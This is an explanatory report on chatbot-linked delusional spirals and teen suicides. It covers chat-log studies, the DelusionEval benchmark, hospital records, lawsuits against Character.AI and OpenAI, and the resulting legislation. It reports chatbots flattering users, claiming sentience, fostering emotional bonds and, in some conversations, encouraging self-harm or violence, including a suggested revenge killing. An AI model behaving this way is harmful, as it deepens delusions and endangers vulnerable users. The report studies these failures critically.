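The Times also ran a small test of whether other chatbots would have done better. Reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and asked them to continue it. Both replied much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had rejected the same story when Brooks presented it from the beginning, so the preceding conversation seemed to matter more than the brand of chatbot.

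One reader of the article was a man in New York State who uses his middle name, James, in public. He had spent $900 on computer equipment to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, and still believed in the project when he started reading. A few paragraphs in, he realised the same thing had happened to him. He now moderates the Human Line group with Brooks.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the experts who read Brooks's transcript for the Times. Until then he had studied how chatbots responded to simulated patients. He told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that real users' data seemed "the natural next step". The resulting study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), was the first to examine such logs in detail.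 Samuel Paech, an independent researcher who had built his own test for delusional chats, co-wrote it.

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their logs. They advertised through social media, public announcements and word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied more logs, with the owners' consent, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, that they could not process (such as image files), or that showed no sign of delusion. That left 19 people and 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. One of the 19 had died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

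Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots did. The 391,562 messages were too many to label by hand, so the researchers had a Gemini model score each message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted each label, and counted only the high scores.

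By this measure, 15.5 per cent of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic in some way. That figure is easy to misread because one of the six sycophancy codes, which applied to 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages, covers summarising what the user has just said, something a good therapist also does.

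How far to trust these rates depends on the labelling. The researchers checked 560 messages by hand and reported agreement as kappa, a statistic that allows for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model matched the majority of human coders on 77.9 per cent of the messages, with a kappa of 0.57, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 49 per cent agreement. The human coders agreed with one another only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.61. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the messages, because it is often hard to tell whether someone who writes about waking up a machine's soul means it.

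Agreement also varied widely between codes. For messages in which the chatbot exaggerated its own abilities, the kappa between the model and the humans was 0.08, barely better than chance, so results that depend on this code deserve little weight. Moore and colleagues checked the most serious flagged messages by hand. The model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, of which two researchers confirmed 69, and 133 as expressing violent thoughts, of which they confirmed 82. They did not search the rest of the logs for messages the model had missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

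After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 per cent. It did worse with violent thoughts, encouraging them in a third of cases and discouraging them in a sixth. (One passage of the paper gives 17 per cent as the rate of encouragement, which looks like a mix-up with the rate of discouragement.) One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him.

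The study also linked certain messages to longer conversations. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, even allowing for how far the conversation had already gone. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50 per cent longer. Chatbots may keep people talking by saying such things. But someone already attached to a chatbot will both talk to it for longer and prompt more declarations of love from it, and this analysis cannot separate the two explanations.

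### What volunteered logs leave out

Selection effects shaped this study's sample at several points. Many participants came from a support group whose members already believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. People still in a spiral have no reason to volunteer, and James would not have done so before he read about Brooks. People whose chatbots had talked them out of a strange idea would have no reason to volunteer either. Finally, the researchers removed logs without delusions, so delusions appear in all 19 because the study required them.

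The study also had no comparison group. To learn whether flattery leads to delusions, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots flatter those people in 70 per cent of messages too, the amount of flattery does not distinguish the two groups, and its likelihood ratio is 1. Flattery might still be dangerous for a vulnerable minority, but these logs could not show that. The logs also lacked diagnoses and medical histories, and often the rest of the user's chats. Moore and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and Moore cautiously told Harrison Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

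None of this weakens the users' own main claims, which were that chatbots had told them they were geniuses, claimed to be conscious and sometimes encouraged them to do dangerous things. One authentic log is enough to establish that a chatbot can do this, just as one mislabelled photograph was enough in the Google Photos case. The study was also unlikely to be biased against the industry, since OpenAI and Google helped fund it.

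### Turning the transcripts into a test

OpenAI could reply that GPT-4o was an old model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer ones behave better, using the transcripts of 18 of these users. The test draws on 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, most of them harmful. The researchers gave a new model the real conversation up to a user's message and asked it for the next reply. They then returned to the original transcript for the following message, so the new model was always continuing a conversation that another chatbot had helped create. GPT-5.1 scored the replies.

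| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of a bond with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Helping with self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The first two columns should be nearly the same, since GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies. They differ partly because the researchers picked conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. If a model endorses a delusion in half its replies, at random, and researchers rerun it on only the cases where it did so, it will endorse the delusion in about half of them without having improved. GPT-5.4 is therefore more fairly compared with the second column, and that comparison still shows a large improvement.

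The researchers suggest that the gap may also exist because ChatGPT had instructions and memories of earlier chats that the test did not reproduce. Brooks's conversation took place a few months after OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across chats, and Toner thought this memory might make such spirals worse. If she is right, the test makes every model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 32.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a bond with the user in 27.0 per cent of replies, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1 per cent of replies. Letting a model reason before answering made little difference. For example, one Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim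 to be sentient "in a scientific sense", then wrote that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

The most useful result for judging users' accounts is that chatbots behaved worse in longer conversations. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the test conversation, the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and the rate of claims of a bond by about 6, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Members of the Human Line had long said that hours of rambling conversation were common to their experiences. Brooks's conversation ran to more than 5,000 exchanges, so a company that tests its models on single questions, or even on 20 messages, will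 probably underestimate the danger to someone like him.

The test still relies on conversations from 18 volunteers, who each contributed between 3 and 99. When the researchers left out any one volunteer, GPT-5.4 still showed an improvement and the other main comparisons kept the same direction. Psychiatric News, published by the American Psychiatric Association, reported on a study that did not depend on volunteers. Elaine Shen and colleagues tested several versions of ChatGPT with prompts of the kind a psychotic person might write. Every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable for clinical use.

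### Evidence from clinics

Doctors can add a medical history, which the chat logs lack. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by psychiatrists in San Francisco, describes a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic before. She worked in medicine, had experience with language models and understood how they work. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. Her chat log shows that both she and the chatbot contributed to what followed. She urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace her brother, but later told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She was in hospital hours later.

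Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication and returned three months later. By then she had stopped that medication, resumed a prescribed stimulant, slept badly while travelling and started having long conversations with ChatGPT again. Any of these could have contributed. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can encourage a first psychosis as it develops, but it doesn't show that she would have stayed well without one. In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors decided that the chatbot was one of several influences on their patient but not the main cause.

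Hospital records can show whether there are more such patients. Østergaard, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark from September 2022 to June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested (Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*). They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 of them. Eleven had worse delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to harm themselves, and five had used a chatbot to count calories obsessively during an eating disorder. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. Danish doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only patients who happened to mention one.

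A larger American study followed in October 2026, after clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients with delusions related to AI. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients and classed 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, adds that 17 psychotic patients had used AI in ways that seemed neutral.

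Of the 28 patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 61 per cent were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 per cent of those who had delusions about AI without using it. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 per cent of cases and had rarely set off new ones, so the higher share of first episodes does not mean that chatbots made healthy people psychotic. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis turn to a chatbot because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. With only 28 patients, the 61 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the scale used to rate the chatbot's role is not clinically validated.

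The study also found that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and the researchers connect this timing with that model's sycophancy. If cases had occurred at a steady rate, about 16 would have come after the release. But far more people were using chatbots by 2025, and doctors were more likely to ask about them after the press reports, so the timing is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular.

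OpenAI has much more data. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million users at the time.

| Source | Group covered | Cases | How a case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 11 with worse delusions (0.02%) | A patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down |
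| Vanderbilt records | 215,712 mental health patients | 28 with chatbot-linked psychosis (0.013%) | As above |
| OpenAI's estimate | About 800 million weekly users | About 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) | OpenAI's analysis of its users' conversations |

The hospital figures are probably too low, because doctors record only what they hear about. OpenAI's figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, and it does not show whether ChatGPT made any of them worse. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged even one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. But the method would also miss people who express their delusions in ways it does not detect.

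Nobody outside the company can check the estimate. According to an article from Santa Clara University, Adler, who had called for more disclosure, also warned that AI companies tend to publish information suggesting they are "on top of" the problem. Still, the figure was an embarrassing admission, like Anthropic's account of its bugs, and it suggested that the events users and families described were not isolated.

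### Cause, earlier illness and the name

Some psychiatrists think the evidence does not yet justify the alarm. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, said in an interview reposted by Spill that what he saw in emergency departments and clinics was "very different" from the press reports. The Vanderbilt figures partly support him, since they show only 28 patients in more than three years. But hundreds of millions of people use the product, so a condition that is rare in any one hospital can still affect many people. Hospitals also see only some of those affected. Brooks went to a therapist, so he would not have appeared in an emergency department's figures.

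Torous and others also object that most of these patients were already vulnerable. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the chair of psychiatry at the University of Michigan compares chatbots to other triggers of a first episode, such as a strong drug or a bereavement. This argument concerns who is at risk and does not show that chatbots are harmless. A drug that causes psychosis only in some people is still harmful, and a company that sells a product to everyone has to expect that vulnerable people will use it. Prior vulnerability does affect which prevention measures would work. If chatbots mainly worsen an illness that has already begun, asking patients about their use of AI would help many of them, but it would do little for people like Brooks, who had no psychiatric history.

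The objection about cause is harder to answer. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that existing reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and has grand ideas, and all three would lead to long, strange conversations with a chatbot even if the chatbot had no effect on the mania. The logs show that the chatbot agreed with the ideas, but not what would have happened if it had disagreed.

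People have also built delusions around new technology for over a century. A classic 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them through invisible wires. Those who think chatbots are different reply that the influencing machine never answered back. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a paper by British and German psychiatrists, who argue that a chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, tailors its answers to that user and avoids contradiction, and so helps create the delusion. This fits Brooks's transcript well, since ChatGPT introduced the encryption, the surveillance and the levitation machine after he made a vague remark about dimensions.

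"AI psychosis" is a poor name for what the users describe, whatever its cause. It is not a diagnosis, and Chereches (2026), in *Over-Defined, Under-Operationalized*, counted six definitions, none precise enough for screening patients or choosing research subjects. An analysis led by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin found delusions in the reported cases but not the hallucinations or disordered thought of an illness such as schizophrenia, according to Briefly's *New Paper Finds Cases of "AI Psychosis" Manifesting Differently From Schizophrenia*. Moore and colleagues therefore use the term "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a disease. Members of the Human Line mostly speak of "spirals", which suits the evidence better than "psychosis" because it describes what happened in the conversation and leaves the diagnosis open.

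Researchers could learn more about what causes these delusions by comparing patients' chat logs with their medical histories. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford to do this. In principle, the comparison could show whether the symptoms or the long conversations came first.

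## Bereaved parents before courts and legislatures

When a user has died, the family has to piece together what happened, often from conversations they hadn't known about, whereas Allan Brooks could describe his own delusional spiral and hand over the chat log. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified to the US Senate in September 2025.

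The parents saw their sons change and later read some of what the chatbots had written. They also claim that the chatbots led to their sons' deaths and that the companies knew of the danger. A chat log can establish what a chatbot wrote, but these two claims need different evidence.

### Garcia's suit against Character.AI

The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out Garcia's account. Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn and left the school basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters and felt he had fallen in love with her. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone.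 Five days later he found it, asked the character whether he could "come home" to her right away, and received an encouraging reply. He died soon afterwards.

Garcia believes that the chatbot was urging her son to die. The exchange is ambiguous, because a model playing a queen in love might have answered an innocent message in the same way. In an earlier conversation, published by The New York Times, Sewell had mentioned suicidal thoughts and the character had told him not to hurt himself. Garcia (2025) also told the Senate, in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, that the chatbot never broke character to say that it was not human and that Sewell should talk to someone who could help. This complaint does not depend on how anyone interprets the last messages.

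She also told the senators that she had not seen everything her son wrote. Her lawyers had read more messages from his last minutes, but she could not read them because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets.

In its motion to dismiss, the company mainly argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, and that the app was a service, to which product liability law does not apply. Google, which had licensed the technology and rehired the founders, argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations.

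The free-speech group FIRE objected in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge had given the First Amendment only a cursory analysis. No higher court ruled on the point in this case because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other families' cases. No jury had heard the evidence, and ABC 17 News reported that the settlement terms were not immediately available.

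### The Raines' suit against OpenAI

After Adam died in April 2025, his father searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. Adam had started using it for homework and gradually began to confide in it. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. The Raines allege that it helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, also alleges that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, as it did with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

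OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI mainly argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

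Both sides' counts can be correct, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still help someone plan to die in other messages. Neither total shows what the chatbot wrote when the danger was greatest, so the order of the messages matters more than the number. OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. The public therefore had only the excerpts each side chose, whereas Brooks had let reporters read all of his transcripts.

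Adam's history makes it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, because a teenager who already had suicidal thoughts might have died anyway. But American injury law generally holds defendants responsible for harming a vulnerable person even if someone less vulnerable would have been unharmed. The terms of use may affect OpenAI's legal liability, but they are not evidence about the cause of death.

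In October 2025 the Raines made a more serious accusation, alleging that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm two months before Adam died by removing the subject from a list of forbidden content in its published guidelines for the model (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025)). Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that the amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Anyone can compare the old and new guidelines, so the claim about the change does not rest on the parents' word. But neither the guidelines nor Adam's chats can show whether anyone at OpenAI intended to expose users to harm, because that depends on internal decisions.

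### From two suits to thirty-three

Seven more people or families sued OpenAI in November 2025. Four suits were over the deaths of people aged 17, 23, 26 and 48, and Brooks and two other survivors brought the other three. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked California's courts to handle these cases together with the Raines'. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the lawyers' motion helpful but "a partisan presentation". For example, the motion states flatly that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", a stronger claim than most psychiatrists who have studied the question make.

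The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the coordination request in February, bringing the number of coordinated cases to twelve. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over. The Raines may have objected because their case was the furthest along and they had the most to lose from a pause.

Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service.

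These 33 accounts of how ChatGPT works are not independent. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which brought the November suits, had also brought Garcia's suit. Her Senate testimony about Character.AI and their motion about ChatGPT both list "anthropomorphic mannerisms", heightened sycophancy and a memory that stores intimate details, although different companies built the two products. The wording probably came from the lawyers, so its repetition adds little evidence. Each family found its own chat logs, so the logs are separate evidence.

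One of the newest suits contains both weak and strong evidence. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. He said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. That frequency would be unsurprising in any conversation about Stoic philosophy, which Mathias had been discussing. The suit also alleges that Mathias told ChatGPT he wanted to schedule posts to appear after his death, and that it complied. If the log confirms this, it is much stronger evidence of a fault, and would also show that the safeguards OpenAI had added since Adam's death could still fail.

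### How a court decides what to believe

When deciding whether to dismiss the complaint that began Garcia's lawsuit, the judge assumed that its factual claims were true and asked whether they would give her a plausible legal case. A false complaint by a good lawyer can pass that test as easily as a true one, so surviving a motion to dismiss is almost no evidence that a complaint's factual claims are true.

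Campaigners often read too much into such rulings. The judge in Garcia's case kept Character.AI's founders as defendants but left open whether the court had jurisdiction over them, and one founder, Noam Shazeer, was still contesting it in September 2025. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* wrote that she had "pierced the corporate veil", meaning that she had held the founders personally answerable for the company's actions. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins of this kind may offer plaintiffs "false hope".

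In the next stage, discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, which gives a court evidence that a newspaper or a senator may never get. A family can seek test results, internal warnings and complete server records, and a company can ask for medical and school records that complicate the family's account. Much of this may stay confidential, as Garcia found with her son's messages.

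Each side then hires expert witnesses, and the judge can exclude those whose methods are unreliable. The hardest question for them is cause. American courts have sometimes reasoned from the relative risk, which is how many times more common an outcome is among people exposed to something than among similar people who are not. If exposure multiplies the risk by R, then a simple estimate of the share of cases among exposed people that would not otherwise have happened is

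(R − 1) / R

In a civil case the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not, and this estimate alone would meet that standard only if R were above 2. If heavy chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by half, it would account for a third of the deaths among heavy users. That would be a terrible toll, but no single family could win on the statistic alone. Nobody has a reliable value of R for chatbots, and it would vary with the person and the conversation. The families will therefore rely mainly on the logs and on experts who can explain how specific replies affected a particular teenager. They do not have to show that the chatbot was the only cause.

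At a trial, each side's lawyers can also cross-examine the other's witnesses. A company's lawyer could ask Garcia what else was troubling Sewell, and her lawyer could ask an engineer why the app did not show him a crisis message. Cross-examination is painful for a parent, but a claim that holds up under it deserves more belief.

Most civil cases settle before trial, and a settlement is weak evidence of fault. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing $50 million and expects to spend $5 million on the trial. Going to court would cost it $10 million on average, so it would save money by settling for anything less, even though it expects to win. It might also settle to keep embarrassing documents private. Character.AI's settlement ended the case that might have tested Garcia's account most thoroughly.

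### The Senate hearing

On 16 September 2025 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley, heard three parents: Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe. Raine said that ChatGPT had begun as a homework helper and become "a confidant and then a suicide coach". Doe, whose son had survived, said that Character.AI had tried to force her into private arbitration under terms he had accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. An executive from the advocacy group Common Sense Media and a psychologist from the American Psychological Association also testified, but nobody from an AI company did.

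Senators choose the witnesses at a Senate hearing, often because they expect to agree with them. Witnesses submit written statements and answer questions for a few minutes at a time. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but no opposing lawyer cross-examines them to catch honest mistakes. For instance, Garcia said that Shazeer had "bragged" that his product would "replace your mom". The remark came from a podcast, and in court Shazeer's lawyer would probably have asked whether he was joking.

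Garcia's testimony was most reliable on what she had seen and on the company's refusal to release her son's messages. She was less able to know whether the companies "knew exactly what they were doing", although her lawyers had gathered public remarks by the founders to support this claim. She also said that her son's case was not rare. She had spoken to other parents with similar stories, but a bereaved campaigner will naturally hear from such families. Her written statement supported the point with Common Sense Media's risk assessment of Character.AI, but a product risk assessment does not measure how many children have been harmed.

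### What followed, and what the parents caused

Several companies and legislatures acted within weeks of the hearing, but some had decided to do so earlier.

| Date | Step | Link to the parents |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Published on the day the Raines sued; it refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" |
| 11 September 2025 | California's legislature passes SB 243 | Garcia had campaigned for it; the Senate hearing came five days later |
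| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages | Published hours before the hearing |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act | Hawley, who chaired the hearing, sponsors it, and parents join the announcement |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | The company cites news reports and regulators' questions |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general write to 13 AI companies | The letter covers harm to adults as well as children |
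| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | The suits resemble earlier ones against Meta |

The parents' influence is clearest in the two pieces of legislation. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, cited Sewell's death as a reason for it. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Injured users can sue. The Senate hearing can't have been why the legislature passed the bill, but it might have encouraged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it in October.

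The GUARD Act is the bill most closely connected to the hearing. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify every user's age, and make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that encourages suicide or sexual conduct. Garcia had asked the senators for age checks and a ban on "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

OpenAI's plan to estimate users' ages was probably a response to the Raines' suit and the coming hearing, but the company had also announced parental controls two weeks earlier and was facing a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. Character.AI's decision is easier to trace to public pressure because the company cited it. That pressure came from lawsuits, reporters and regulators at the same time, and the company did not single out the testimony in its announcement.

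The state attorneys general wrote mainly about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for safeguards that included independent audits. Delusional spirals among adults were at least as important to their letter as the deaths of teenagers. The states' lawsuits of October 2026 are even less directly connected to the bereaved parents. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, suggest that a large settlement with Meta that August may have encouraged the suits. The eight states also shared lawyers and used long identical passages in their complaints, so these are no more independent of one another than the families' complaints are.

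Some laws that took effect after the hearing did not result from it. New York enacted its rules on AI companions in May 2025, before the hearing, although they took effect in November. The Center for Humane Technology credits lawsuits such as Garcia's with prompting chatbot bills in seven states in 2025. Some link is likely, but the centre campaigns on the issue and has an interest in saying the lawsuits worked.

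Neither SB 243 nor the GUARD Act as introduced gives parents a right to a dead child's messages. Garcia had asked for this right, and she knew more about it from experience than about any of her other requests.

### Whether grief makes bad rules

Few politicians want to argue with a bereaved parent, which is a good reason to worry about laws that follow such testimony. A few terrible cases can push legislators towards rules that look worse once someone counts everyone they affect.

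The number of lawsuits does not show that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have discussed it with ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If chatbots help even a small share of these people, a rule requiring chatbots to refuse to talk to them could lead to deaths. In the Danish hospital records, chatbots seemed to help almost as many patients as they might have harmed.

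Age checks also burden people who are in no danger. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and its software judges age correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would treat half a million minors as adults, and 4.5 million adults as children until they proved their age, probably with an identity document or a face scan. Someone who wants to ask about depression or sexuality in private may decide not to ask. Newsom accepted part of this argument. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

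A rule can also fail to fit the case that inspired it. The New York Times reported that Sewell knew his favourite character was not real, and the app displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. SB 243's reminder every three hours that a chatbot is not human might therefore not have helped him. The law also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal messages, which would have had a better chance of helping.

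The parents' defenders can reply that nobody else had brought these conversations to light. Sewell's therapist did not know they existed, and Character.AI was withholding some of them from his mother. Outside researchers could pose as teenagers to test chatbots, but they had no access to real teenagers' chats. OpenAI had Adam's chats on its servers, and his family says that its software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. On the day his parents sued, the company publicly acknowledged that its safeguards were weak in long conversations.

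This reply justifies hearing the parents and forcing companies to produce their records, but it does not show that the parents know which law would work. The two experts at the Senate hearing agreed with the parents that minors need stronger protection, but the senators had chosen the experts as well as the parents. To compare the good and harm that chatbots do, legislators would also need the conversations in which a suicidal user got help and lived. Bereaved families cannot supply those conversations, and only the companies have them in large numbers.

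## Incident databases and official complaint channels

Most people who see a chatbot do something dangerous can only report it and hope that someone acts. Few will sue its maker or testify to the Senate. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself, and it encourages her, but her sister stops her before she is hurt. The woman has saved the conversation. She could send a report to a public database, to a consumer protection agency or, depending on where she lives, to an office that enforces one of the new AI laws. None of them has a legal deadline for telling her what happened to her report.

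### The AI Incident Database

An incident database is a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020. Anyone may submit a report, and people who are unsure whether an event qualifies are asked to submit it anyway. Such projects have little money. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they relied mainly on citizens' reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations.

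The submission form asks for a source's web address, title, author, publication date and text, so the woman needs a public document about what happened to her, not just a chat log on her laptop. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) ranks official documents such as court filings first, then independent reporting, then specialist or local sources. First-hand social media posts come last, for cases where they are the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate them. She could post the log herself, but her report would be much more likely to be accepted if a journalist wrote about it, and journalists have their own reasons for choosing stories.

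Once editors have a source, they ask whether it describes a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether there was harm or near-harm, whether the harm would probably have happened without that system, and whether the evidence is adequate. The woman's case would probably pass. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near-harm if someone or something outside the system prevented the injury, as her sister did. If the chatbot's own safeguard had prevented it, the event would usually not count. A harmful reply that nobody relied on is normally an "issue", the database's term for a hazard that has not yet led to an event.

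The editors would write that the chatbot "allegedly" encouraged her, because the database records public allegations without ruling on them. This is a sensible way to treat lay testimony, since it preserves the claim without endorsing it. They would also normally leave out her name, although she might have had to publish it for her account to reach the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that editors can't avoid some uncertainty about causes, the extent of harm and technical details.

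Many harms never enter the database. Its rules generally exclude degraded performance that has no serious consequences, so most of the complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026 would not have qualified, even though Anthropic confirmed the faults. A study that finds a harmful pattern without identifying individual events is classed as an issue, not an incident. People whose applications are rejected by a program may not know that software was involved, and no reporter will hear of it. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent rich countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language news. They warn researchers that a lack of records doesn't show that a country or an industry has had no incidents.

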